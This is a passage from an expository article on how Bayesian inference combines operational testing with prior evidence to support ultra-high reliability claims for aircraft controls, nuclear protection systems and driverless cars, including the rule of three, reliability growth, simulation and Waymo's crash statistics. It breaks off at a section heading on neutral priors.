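# Combining operational testing with prior evidence in Bayesian safety arguments for ultra-high reliability systems

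## What an ultra-high reliability claim says and what evidence bears on it

A claim of ultra-high reliability asserts a failure probability so low that no practical amount of failure-free operation could demonstrate it. Such reliability is required where a single malfunction can kill many people, or where thousands of copies of one design will run for decades. Examples include airliner flight controls, nuclear reactor shutdown systems and, more recently, driverless cars. Engineers justifying such a claim can test the system, but they also have other evidence, such as how simple the design is and how thoroughly the developers checked it. Bayesian inference, which treats probability as strength of belief, lets them combine both in one calculation. An assessor first states how probable the different possible failure rates are, then revises those probabilities in light of the test results.

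### Where the numbers come from

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require any catastrophic failure condition in a large civil aircraft to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "extremely improbable" corresponds to an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for systems. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them. The 10⁻⁹ limit therefore applies to each failure condition, and the allowance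 for the whole aircraft is larger.

A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, but a target of one failure in that time is reasonable given how many hours a whole fleet of aircraft flies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a lifetime of 30 years. If each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 100 million hours, and at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of failures is ten. Since the system is likely to be one of many critical systems on board, limiting its chance of failure to 0.1 over the life of the fleet is not too strict a requirement.

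A reactor protection system has to act only when the plant gets into trouble, so its reliability is measured as the probability of failure on demand (pfd), where a demand is one occasion that calls for the system to act. For Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the east of England, the claim was 10⁻⁴ for the computerised protection system alone. The claim for that system combined with a second, hardware-based one was 10⁻⁷, and only for the most frequent faults. These figures appear in HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment*, in which the Health and Safety Executive, then Britain's nuclear regulator, examined a newer design, the UK EPR. Its designers, EDF and AREVA, claimed 10⁻⁵ for one computer platform, 10⁻⁴ for another and 10⁻⁹ for the two combined. The assessor thought even the separate claims would prove "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate", let alone the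 combined one. By the time of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the designers had lowered their claims for the computers and added a safety system that used no computers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had found the episode discouraging because the requirement had become a hundred times stricter in twenty years and the ability to check such requirements had not kept pace.

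For driverless cars, the usual measure is the probability of a fatal accident per mile driven (pfm). Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per hundred million miles, a pfm of about 10⁻⁸. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives 10⁻¹⁰ as an example of a likely target and mentions goals two or three orders of magnitude better than the average human driver.

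### Why redundancy does not remove design faults

The combined EPR figure is the product of the two separate ones, which is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Independence is sometimes a fair assumption for parts that wear out. If a valve sticks once in a thousand demands, and a second valve sticks just as often for unrelated reasons, both will stick on about one demand in a million. But a design fault, meaning a mistake in the specification or the program, is in every copy from the start, so a second copy of the program fails on the same inputs as the first.

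Engineers have tried to overcome this by having separate teams write different versions of a program. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments with the method and concluded that it improves reliability, but by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one demand in a hundred is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each version then has a pfd of 10⁻³. Even if the teams' mistakes on the hard demands are unrelated, both versions fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10), a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that multiplying their pfds would give. For the EPR, HSE noted that one company had originally developed both computer platforms and that the plant's control systems were heavily interconnected.

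Older branches of engineering can also rely on safety margins. A bridge that can carry three times its expected load will probably survive a small design error. Software has no obvious equivalent of load. It fails on particular combinations of events, and a program that handles one value correctly may mishandle the next. Moving the same functions into electronic hardware seldom helps, because the mistakes come from the complexity of the task.

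### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

A program does not tire, and from the same starting state it responds to the same input in the same way every time. It may seem odd to give such a thing a failure probability. The randomness is in the inputs. Suppose a protection program always mishandles a fall in pressure that coincides with the loss of one sensor, and that one demand in 50,000 has this form. The program fails on that combination with certainty, and its pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁵. In general, if F is the set of inputs on which a program fails and Q(x) is the probability that a demand presents input x, then

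pfd = the sum of Q(x) over all x in F.

The probabilities Q(x) make up the operational profile, which describes how often different inputs or conditions occur in use. The same program has a different profile in another plant, and so a different pfd. Operational testing, which means running the system and recording its failures, must therefore take place under conditions statistically similar to those of real use.

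Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, or roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If one such fault had catastrophic effects, its failure rate would be about twenty times the aviation figure.

Two simple models connect a failure probability with the results a tester should expect. In the Bernoulli model, every demand, or every mile, has the same small probability x of failure, whatever happened on the others. The probability of n demands without a failure is (1 − x)ⁿ. The Poisson model suits a system that runs continuously, such as a flight control computer. Failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, and the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). For small probabilities, the two models give almost the same answers. Both assume that neither the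 system nor its surroundings change, which is at best an approximation for a car whose makers keep updating the software. Zhao and colleagues accept this assumption as a starting point for a finished version of a vehicle in stable conditions.

### Uncertainty about the rate itself

Even with the right model, nobody knows the value of x, the failure rate. It is a fixed property of this system in this use, so more evidence reduces the assessor's uncertainty about it. Whether the next demand will present one of the fatal inputs is also uncertain, but that is a matter of chance, which more evidence doesn't change and which would remain even if every fault were known.

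A claim therefore needs both a bound p, which the system's failure rate must not exceed, and a confidence c, the assessor's probability that the true rate is within p. The confidence is easy to forget. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system has a pfd of 10⁻⁶ but allows a 1% chance that something has gone badly wrong and the pfd is 10⁻². The assessor's probability that the system fails on the next demand is then about 10⁻⁴, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that if they were to rewrite their 1993 paper, the main change would probably be greater emphasis on this kind of doubt.

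Claims of this form belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British regulators reviewed the safety case for the EPR reactor by examining first its claims, then the arguments for them, and finally the evidence.

### Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a belief when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

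P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses being considered. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

Take a protection system that is either good, with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, or bad, with a pfd of 10⁻², and an assessor who thinks the two equally likely. The system then handles 300 test demands without a failure. A good system would do this with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰, about 0.97, and a bad one with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.049. The posterior probability that the system is good is

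(0.97 × 0.5) / (0.97 × 0.5 + 0.049 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

Real assessments have more than two possibilities, so the prior becomes a probability distribution F over all values that the failure probability X might take. After k failures in n demands or miles, the posterior confidence that X is within the required bound is, in the form that Zhao and colleagues use,

Pr(X ≤ p | k, n) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x).

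This is the same calculation as before. The term xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ measures how well each value x accounts for the test record, and F weights each value by how credible it was before testing. The numerator adds up the weighted terms for the acceptable values of x, and the denominator adds them up for all values.

### Two meanings of confidence

Much of the statistical literature on testing uses "confidence" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with this one because both are expressed as percentages. Classical confidence describes how severe the test is. A system with a pfd of 10⁻² or worse would get through 300 demands without failure at most 4.9% of the time, so a tester who has seen 300 successes may claim 95% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻². This claim requires no prior, but it does not give the probability that this particular system's pfd is below 10⁻².

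Bayesian confidence is the probability that the system is good, given the test results. With even prior odds it also came to 95%, but it matched the classical figure only because of that prior. If the system instead comes from a supplier whose products are good only one time in a hundred, the same 300 successes give a probability of about 17% that this one is good, while the classical figure is still 95%. Most of the supplier's bad systems fail the test, but there are so many of them that those that pass outnumber the good ones.

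Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian sense because it answers the question facing a person who must decide whether to operate the system. They added that the two approaches generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the assessor starts with extremely strong beliefs. An ultra-high reliability claim can only be reached with such beliefs, so the argument depends on whether the assessor can justify them. Specifying a whole distribution F is also risky. Zhao and colleagues point out that choosing a mathematically convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions, which can decide the result when the data contain few or no failures. They propose conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs the assessor can defend.

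### Evidence other than testing

In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) name four sources of evidence for a safety claim besides testing: the design, the development process, prior experience and formal analysis, which includes mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Aviation already uses such evidence. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which developers write down all the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The process is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. None of this evidence directly gives a failure rate. It mostly bears on whether the system contains any faults, which is why some assessors use a probability of perfection.

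A learned component, whose behaviour comes from machine learning instead of a written design, weakens several of these sources of evidence at once. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so reviewers have little to check the component against and there is little to prove about it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, stress that such components are opaque and developed by experiment, which undercuts evidence drawn from the design. In a driverless car, the problem also affects everything that depends on perception, because the car plans its movements using a model of its surroundings built by learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, hold that nobody can assure the accuracy of that model. Prior experience also counts for less, since retraining may change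 behaviour in ways that nobody can predict from the old version.

Research on verifying neural networks continues, and an assessor could add its results to the prior. For now, Zhao and colleagues see more promise in a safety subsystem, a simple monitor meant to bring the car to a safe stop when the main system goes wrong. The monitor may not need machine learning, and its task is narrow enough for engineers to specify in full and verify by conventional methods.

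## What testing without failures can show by itself

Suppose an assessor looks only at the test record, not at the design, the development process or any other evidence. The best possible record contains no failures. The length it needs depends on the required bound p and the confidence c.

### The rule of three

A system that fails with probability p on each trial gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and a worse system has a smaller chance. To claim with confidence c that the failure probability is below p, a tester must run enough trials that a system no better than p would pass with probability at most 1 − c:

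(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − c) / p.

At 95% classical confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% the figure is 4.6/p. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more testing, while each tenfold tightening of the bound takes ten times as much.

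For a protection system with a required pfd of 10⁻⁴, the rule gives 30,000 demands without a failure. For the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous running. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. This would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, twelve and a half years. Zhao and colleagues give an example target of 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, which would require 30 billion miles and take the same hundred cars nearly 1,400 years.

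These are minimum figures because they assume no failures. A system whose true failure rate is exactly p has only a 5% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure, and even a system ten times better fails the test about a quarter of the time. One failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, which is 435 million miles for the human fatality rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20%, if the rate were 1.09 per hundred million miles, would take 8.8 billion miles and involve about 96 deaths. If driverless cars were 20% safer than people, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars.

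More common events are much easier to measure. Human driving leads to about 77 reported injuries per hundred million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse.

### Extra copies and extra versions

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that numbers like these put ultra-high reliability out of reach of any statistical method. The two NASA engineers took a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. With several copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is that figure divided by the number of copies:

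| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Running copies in parallel shortens the wait, but the total running time is still 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli noted that fault-tolerant flight computers cost so much that more than ten can rarely be tested at once, and that a satisfactory estimate needs more than one failure. Cars are cheaper, and a company can put thousands on the road, so parallel running helps far more there than in aviation.

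Hours from different copies are not always interchangeable, though. Daniels and Tudor (2022) doubt that failure rates suit software at all. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th execution. A million copies that each run for an hour may never reach that count. They also describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020 along with every other copy. The counter problem can be handled if the system restarts before each use. If a flight computer always boots up before take-off, the natural trial is one whole flight, and flights by different aircraft can be added together. A system that runs for months without a restart needs trials that are months long. Restarting does not prevent the calendar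 failure, and only a test that includes 29 February will reveal it.

Multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions would also shorten the test, but only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish independence at the level required. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, they would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a tester could run both for a hundred years and would probably never see them fail together, so the test would appear to confirm a rate a thousand times too low. The probability that two versions fail together enters the system's failure probability directly, without being multiplied by anything small, so measuring it requires the same enormous test as before.

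### Repairing faults during the test

Real testing turns up failures, and engineers repair the faults that caused them. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the repaired program has become. If reliability improved quickly enough, a tester might hope to extrapolate to the target reliability without waiting for 3/p hours of failure-free operation.

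Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied such a model to failure data from a command and control system. The times below are in the same units of running time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Each unit of improvement took about 43 units of testing between the 40th and 50th failures, and about 113 between the 120th and 130th. Littlewood and Strigini saw this pattern consistently in their other work. It occurs because engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one of them improves reliability less.

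Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend to the aviation target, using data from six experimental programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and a straight line fitted the logarithms of the probabilities fairly well. But a flight computer that reads its inputs ten times a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted line, the program would reach that probability after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the line continues for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

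A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Most growth models assume that repairs always work, or average out the bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought these assumptions unacceptable for a safety-critical program, because they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The rule of three then applies again, but only to the hours since the last repair. As Daniels and Tudor point out, 10,000 hours with no failures is very different from 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs. Neither program has any known faults at the end, but the second probably has more undiscovered ones.

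### Faster tests and simulated ones

A computer can run some tests much faster than the events they simulate would occur in operation. Butler and Finelli considered a system that must handle its inputs for ten hours with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, where each test takes a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs a second, the expected testing time before a failure is 1.14 million years. With one input an hour it is 32 years, and with one a month it is 16 days. In principle, ultra-high reliability can therefore be tested for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli did not expect many real-time systems to benefit, because flight controls need at least ten inputs a second and slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

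Hardware has improved a great deal since then, and computing time is no longer the obstacle for a small program. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran at 320 cases a second on a single processor core. At that speed, one core would run 30,000 cases in about a minute and a half and 3 billion in less than four months.

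Most of the running time in Ashmore's tests went on checking the answers. Without the check, each core could have run around a million cases a second. The check is a test oracle, meaning whatever decides if an output is correct. The rule of three holds only if the oracle catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, 3/p clean results support a bound of 2p. If the oracle and the program both come from the same mistaken specification, the oracle will accept the resulting wrong answers however many tests are run. The rule also requires that the test hardware behave like the real hardware and that the cases follow the operational profile.

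A simulator for driverless cars has to imitate streets, weather and other road users as well. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. It estimated 4.2 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate it gives for human drivers. But the planner received the true state of the traffic lights and the true positions of surrounding objects, so the experiment could not include a crash that begins when the car fails to see a pedestrian. The result is good evidence that the planner is dangerous, because engineers can replay each crash and see what went wrong. A billion simulated miles without a crash would be little evidence that a real car is safe, because a real car's learned perception makes mistakes.

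Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put the company's software in the place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study shows that the software can handle situations in which people have died, but all of those situations came from human driving, so the study cannot reveal crashes that only a driverless car would cause. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation among the methods that should supplement road testing, but they expected uncertainty to remain even with those methods.

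### Targets that testing can reach

None of this rules out statistical testing of more modest claims, such as the pfd of 10⁻⁴ for the computerised protection system at Sizewell B. If a test rig takes a minute to play the signals of one plant emergency into the computer, 30,000 emergencies take three weeks. Engineers produced quantified reliability estimates for the Sizewell B software in the 1990s, though Ashmore notes that the technique was never widely used.

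IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes such calculations in its informative Annex D. The standard's strictest category for systems that act on demand covers pfds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. For the lower end of that range, Annex D lists 300,000 demands without a failure at 95% confidence, or 460,000 at 99%. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, accept this arithmetic but find the annex sparse and sometimes misleading about when the calculations apply. Assessors had told Ladkin about many developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a reliability level.

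Ladkin and Littlewood say that failure-free operation generally can't establish a system's reliability by itself. The tester has to show that each run is independent of the last and has the same chance of failure, that the records include every failure, and that future inputs will follow the same distribution as past ones. They discuss a developer with 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, far more than the developer's target would require if these conditions held. Treating those hours as a series of independent trials makes sense only if each trial is an entire run from start-up to shutdown, including all the inputs and their timing, and such a run almost never happens twice. A protection system that uses a few signals to determine whether to shut down a reactor fits the model of independent trials much more easily.

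A tester can sometimes try every possible input to a very small program, which removes the need for statistical inference. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals has about 134 million possible inputs, and Ashmore estimated that a 32-core computer could try them all within a day. The result would not depend on the operational profile, but it would still depend on the oracle. If there are too many inputs to try them all, a tester may still be able to try every input that requires the program to make the system safe. This would show whether the program ever fails to act when it should, but not how often it acts unnecessarily.

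### Driverless mileage in 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's test cars, the predecessors of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from the 220 million that Waymo (2026) had reported three months earlier.

Waymo's mileage is ample for assessing injury crashes. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the reduction is 95%, or 55 fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies that Waymo had about three. With three crashes, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03 per million miles at 95% confidence, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

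Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar result with its own method. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found 68% fewer crashes than human drivers have, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for people. The federal data have a serious gap, because companies must report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's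 competitors. The overall reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over the first 7.1 million miles that found an 80% reduction.

Some crashes in these totals had little to do with how the Waymo car drove. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag opened, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Both Waymo and IIHS count crashes regardless of fault, which is right for a comparison with human crash rates. An assessor who wants to know how often the software fails would need a different count.

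Deaths are still so rare that Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it counts them under serious injury or worse instead of reporting them separately. At its recent pace, the fleet would have passed the RAND figure of 275 million miles in early July, far sooner than seemed likely when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. At that time, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the equivalent test would take about 20 years.

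But the RAND figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's has at least one. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a car going about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and killed one person. A human driver in the Waymo's place could have done little to prevent the death, but the human fatality rate includes many deaths of that kind, so a fair comparison has to include them in Waymo's record too. With one fatal crash in the record, the required distance is about 435 million miles.

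The benchmark rate of 1.09 is also open to question because it covers every kind of road and vehicle in the United States, including freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo's published comparisons cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Koopman adds that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average American vehicle, which is about twelve years old, so part of any improvement over the national rate would come from the car rather than its driver.

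If injury crashes have fallen by 82% and serious ones by 95%, it is reasonable to guess that deaths have probably fallen too. But that guess is only sound if different kinds of crash have fallen in similar proportions, and they have not. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, while rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. If the mix of crashes has changed, the share that kill someone may have changed too. Matching human drivers is also a far easier target than 10⁻¹⁰, which would require 30 billion miles of testing, or 150 years at about 50 million miles a quarter.

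### One record from many versions

Waymo's miles also come from a series of different systems. The company changes its software, and in July 2026 it announced that it was preparing driverless operation in four more cities and testing its sixth-generation system on a new model of car. Its published comparisons pool all the driverless miles to date. Waymo says that splitting them would leave too few miles in each group for a clear result, and that researchers have long pooled data this way to measure the overall effect of technologies such as automatic emergency braking.

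Pooling is reasonable for finding out how many injuries the service has prevented. It is a poor way to test the version now on the road, because the derivation of the rule of three uses the same p for every trial. Suppose instead that version 1 has a fatal accident rate of x₁ and drives n₁ miles, version 2 has a rate of x₂ and drives n₂ miles, and so on. The probability that the whole record contains no fatal accident is approximately

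e^(−(n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + …)).

A record without failures therefore supports a bound only on the average failure rate across versions, weighted by mileage. If ten versions each drive 30 million miles without a fatal accident, the combined 300 million miles support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the average rate was below 10⁻⁸ per mile, about the human level. The newest version's own 30 million miles support a bound of only 10⁻⁷ per mile, which is ten times higher.

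Daniels and Tudor therefore argue that any change to the software restarts the test unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. Waymo similarly uses its mileage to measure the effect of its service so far, but relies on a separate safety case, including simulation and other tests, to decide whether a new release is fit for the road. Anyone who wants to count the old versions' miles as evidence for a new one needs a reason, independent of that mileage, to believe that the new version is no more dangerous.

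## Why the belief held before testing has to be strong

A test of any practical length adds very little confidence in an ultra-high reliability claim, so almost all of the confidence has to come from evidence outside the test record. Littlewood and Strigini showed this in 1993 for a system that runs continuously.

### Updating a belief about the failure rate

They used the Poisson model, in which the time to the next failure follows an exponential distribution, and treated the failure rate λ as unknown. To represent the assessor's prior belief about λ, they chose a Gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its density at λ is proportional to

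λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ),

and its mean is a/b. This family makes the update simple. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by e^(−λt₀), the probability of running for t₀ hours without a failure, and the product is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t₀)λ). This is another Gamma distribution, with b + t₀ in place of b. If the test had produced k failures, a would also have become a + k. The prior therefore behaves like an earlier test record of about a failures in b hours, and the real test adds its own failures and hours to it.

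Averaging e^(−λt) over the updated distribution gives the probability that the system will run for another t hours without failing:

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

An assessor with no opinion might be expected to set a and b close to zero, like a test record with nothing in it. That works if the test produces some failures. If it produces none, the area under the updated curve is infinite, so the curve is not a probability distribution and predicts nothing. Littlewood and Strigini instead represented ignorance by a flat prior, which gives every rate the same density (a = 1 and b = 0). The formula then reduces to

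t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is exactly one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. To claim a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours, meaning an even chance of surviving that long, this assessor would need to see 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure.

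Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the flat prior is unrealistic, so they also worked out what prior belief would be sufficient. Suppose the required median time to failure is 10⁶ hours, and the developer can test for only 10³ hours. One prior that meets the requirement after a failure-free test has a = 0.50 and b = 332,333. It gives the system a 49.9% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours before the test, and 50% after it. Another, with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, gives a 45.8% chance before the test. They concluded that anyone who believes the median is 10⁶ hours after such a short test must essentially have believed it beforehand.

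A few Gamma priors start much lower. If b is 1 and a is about 0.1003, the chance of surviving a million hours is 25% before the thousand-hour test and 50% after it. But this belief is odd, because it assigns 47% probability to failure rates above one per thousand hours and 26% to rates below one per million hours. An assessor who holds it thinks the system is probably either very bad or very good, and a thousand hours is long enough to expose most very bad systems.

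### What a test can tell apart

The reason is easier to see with only two possible failure rates, a good one, λ₁, and a bad one, λ₂. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, apply Bayes' theorem to a prior made up of separate rates by multiplying the probability of each one by e^(−λt) and rescaling the results. The rescaling cancels out when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

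posterior odds of good against bad = prior odds × e^((λ₂ − λ₁)t).

The good rate here is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the aviation figure. The table shows the effect of 10,000 failure-free hours, about fourteen months of continuous running, for several bad rates. The last column shows how much testing would be needed to raise an assessor's confidence in the good rate from 50% to 99%.

| Bad rate per hour | 10,000 failure-free hours multiply the odds by | Failure-free hours to go from 50% to 99% |
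|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 22,000 | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.001 | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00009 | 511 million |

A system that fails once in a thousand hours would almost certainly have failed during the test, so a clean record practically rules it out. Systems that fail once in ten million hours or once in a billion would almost certainly have passed, so their records would look the same. In general, t hours of testing give useful evidence only against failure rates of about 1/t or higher, which is the same limit that produces the 3/p rule.

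Real assessors have to consider more than two rates. Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 25% to each of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the probability of 10⁻³ has dropped to about 0.002%, and the other three have risen to 31%, 34% and 34%. The test has almost ruled out the worst rate but only slightly changed the relative probabilities of the others. To end up 99% confident that the rate is 10⁻⁹ and not 10⁻⁷, the assessor has to be 98.999% confident before the test.

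When the target is less extreme, testing and the prior can both contribute substantially. *Rigorously assessing software reliability and safety* (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) illustrates this with a required pfd of 10⁻⁴ and two hypothetical development processes. A product of the mediocre process has a 21% risk of missing the target before testing, and 10,000 successful tests reduce that risk to 5%. For a product of the better process, the same tests reduce the risk from 5% to 1%. An untested product of the better process is therefore about as likely to meet the target as a product of the mediocre process that has passed 10,000 tests. If the target were 10⁻⁹, 10,000 successful tests would barely change the risk for either product.

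### How the tail of the prior changes the answer

When an assessor says "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is within 10⁻⁶ per hour," the result also depends on how the other 10% is spread over higher failure rates. Suppose three assessors all give a 90% probability to a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and disagree only about how high the rate is otherwise. Each then sees 10,000 hours without a failure.

| Rate in the other 10% of cases | Expected rate before the test | Expected rate after the test | Confidence in 10⁻⁶ after the test |
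|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.9995% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 90.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 90.2% |

The assessor who feared a gross fault starts with by far the highest expected failure rate and finishes with the lowest, because the test would have exposed one. The other two assessors learn almost nothing from the test. An assessor with mild doubts therefore has the greater difficulty, because no feasible test can settle them.

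Experts' beliefs about failure rates also tend to be lopsided, with a long tail towards high rates. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, modelled such beliefs with lognormal curves, which are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. With the most likely pfd fixed at 0.003, the expected pfd was 0.004 for a narrow spread and 0.01 for a wide one. They also asked twelve experts to judge a safety function from a published case study. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the pfd was below 10⁻², but the expected pfd was still about 10⁻² because the small probability of much worse values raised the average.

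These experts had to give their answers as distributions. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some people doubt whether an expert has a complete distribution in mind, or would commit to more than a single statement such as "90% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻²". If they are right, the rest of the distribution is the kind of unjustified assumption that conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid.

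### Priors that look neutral

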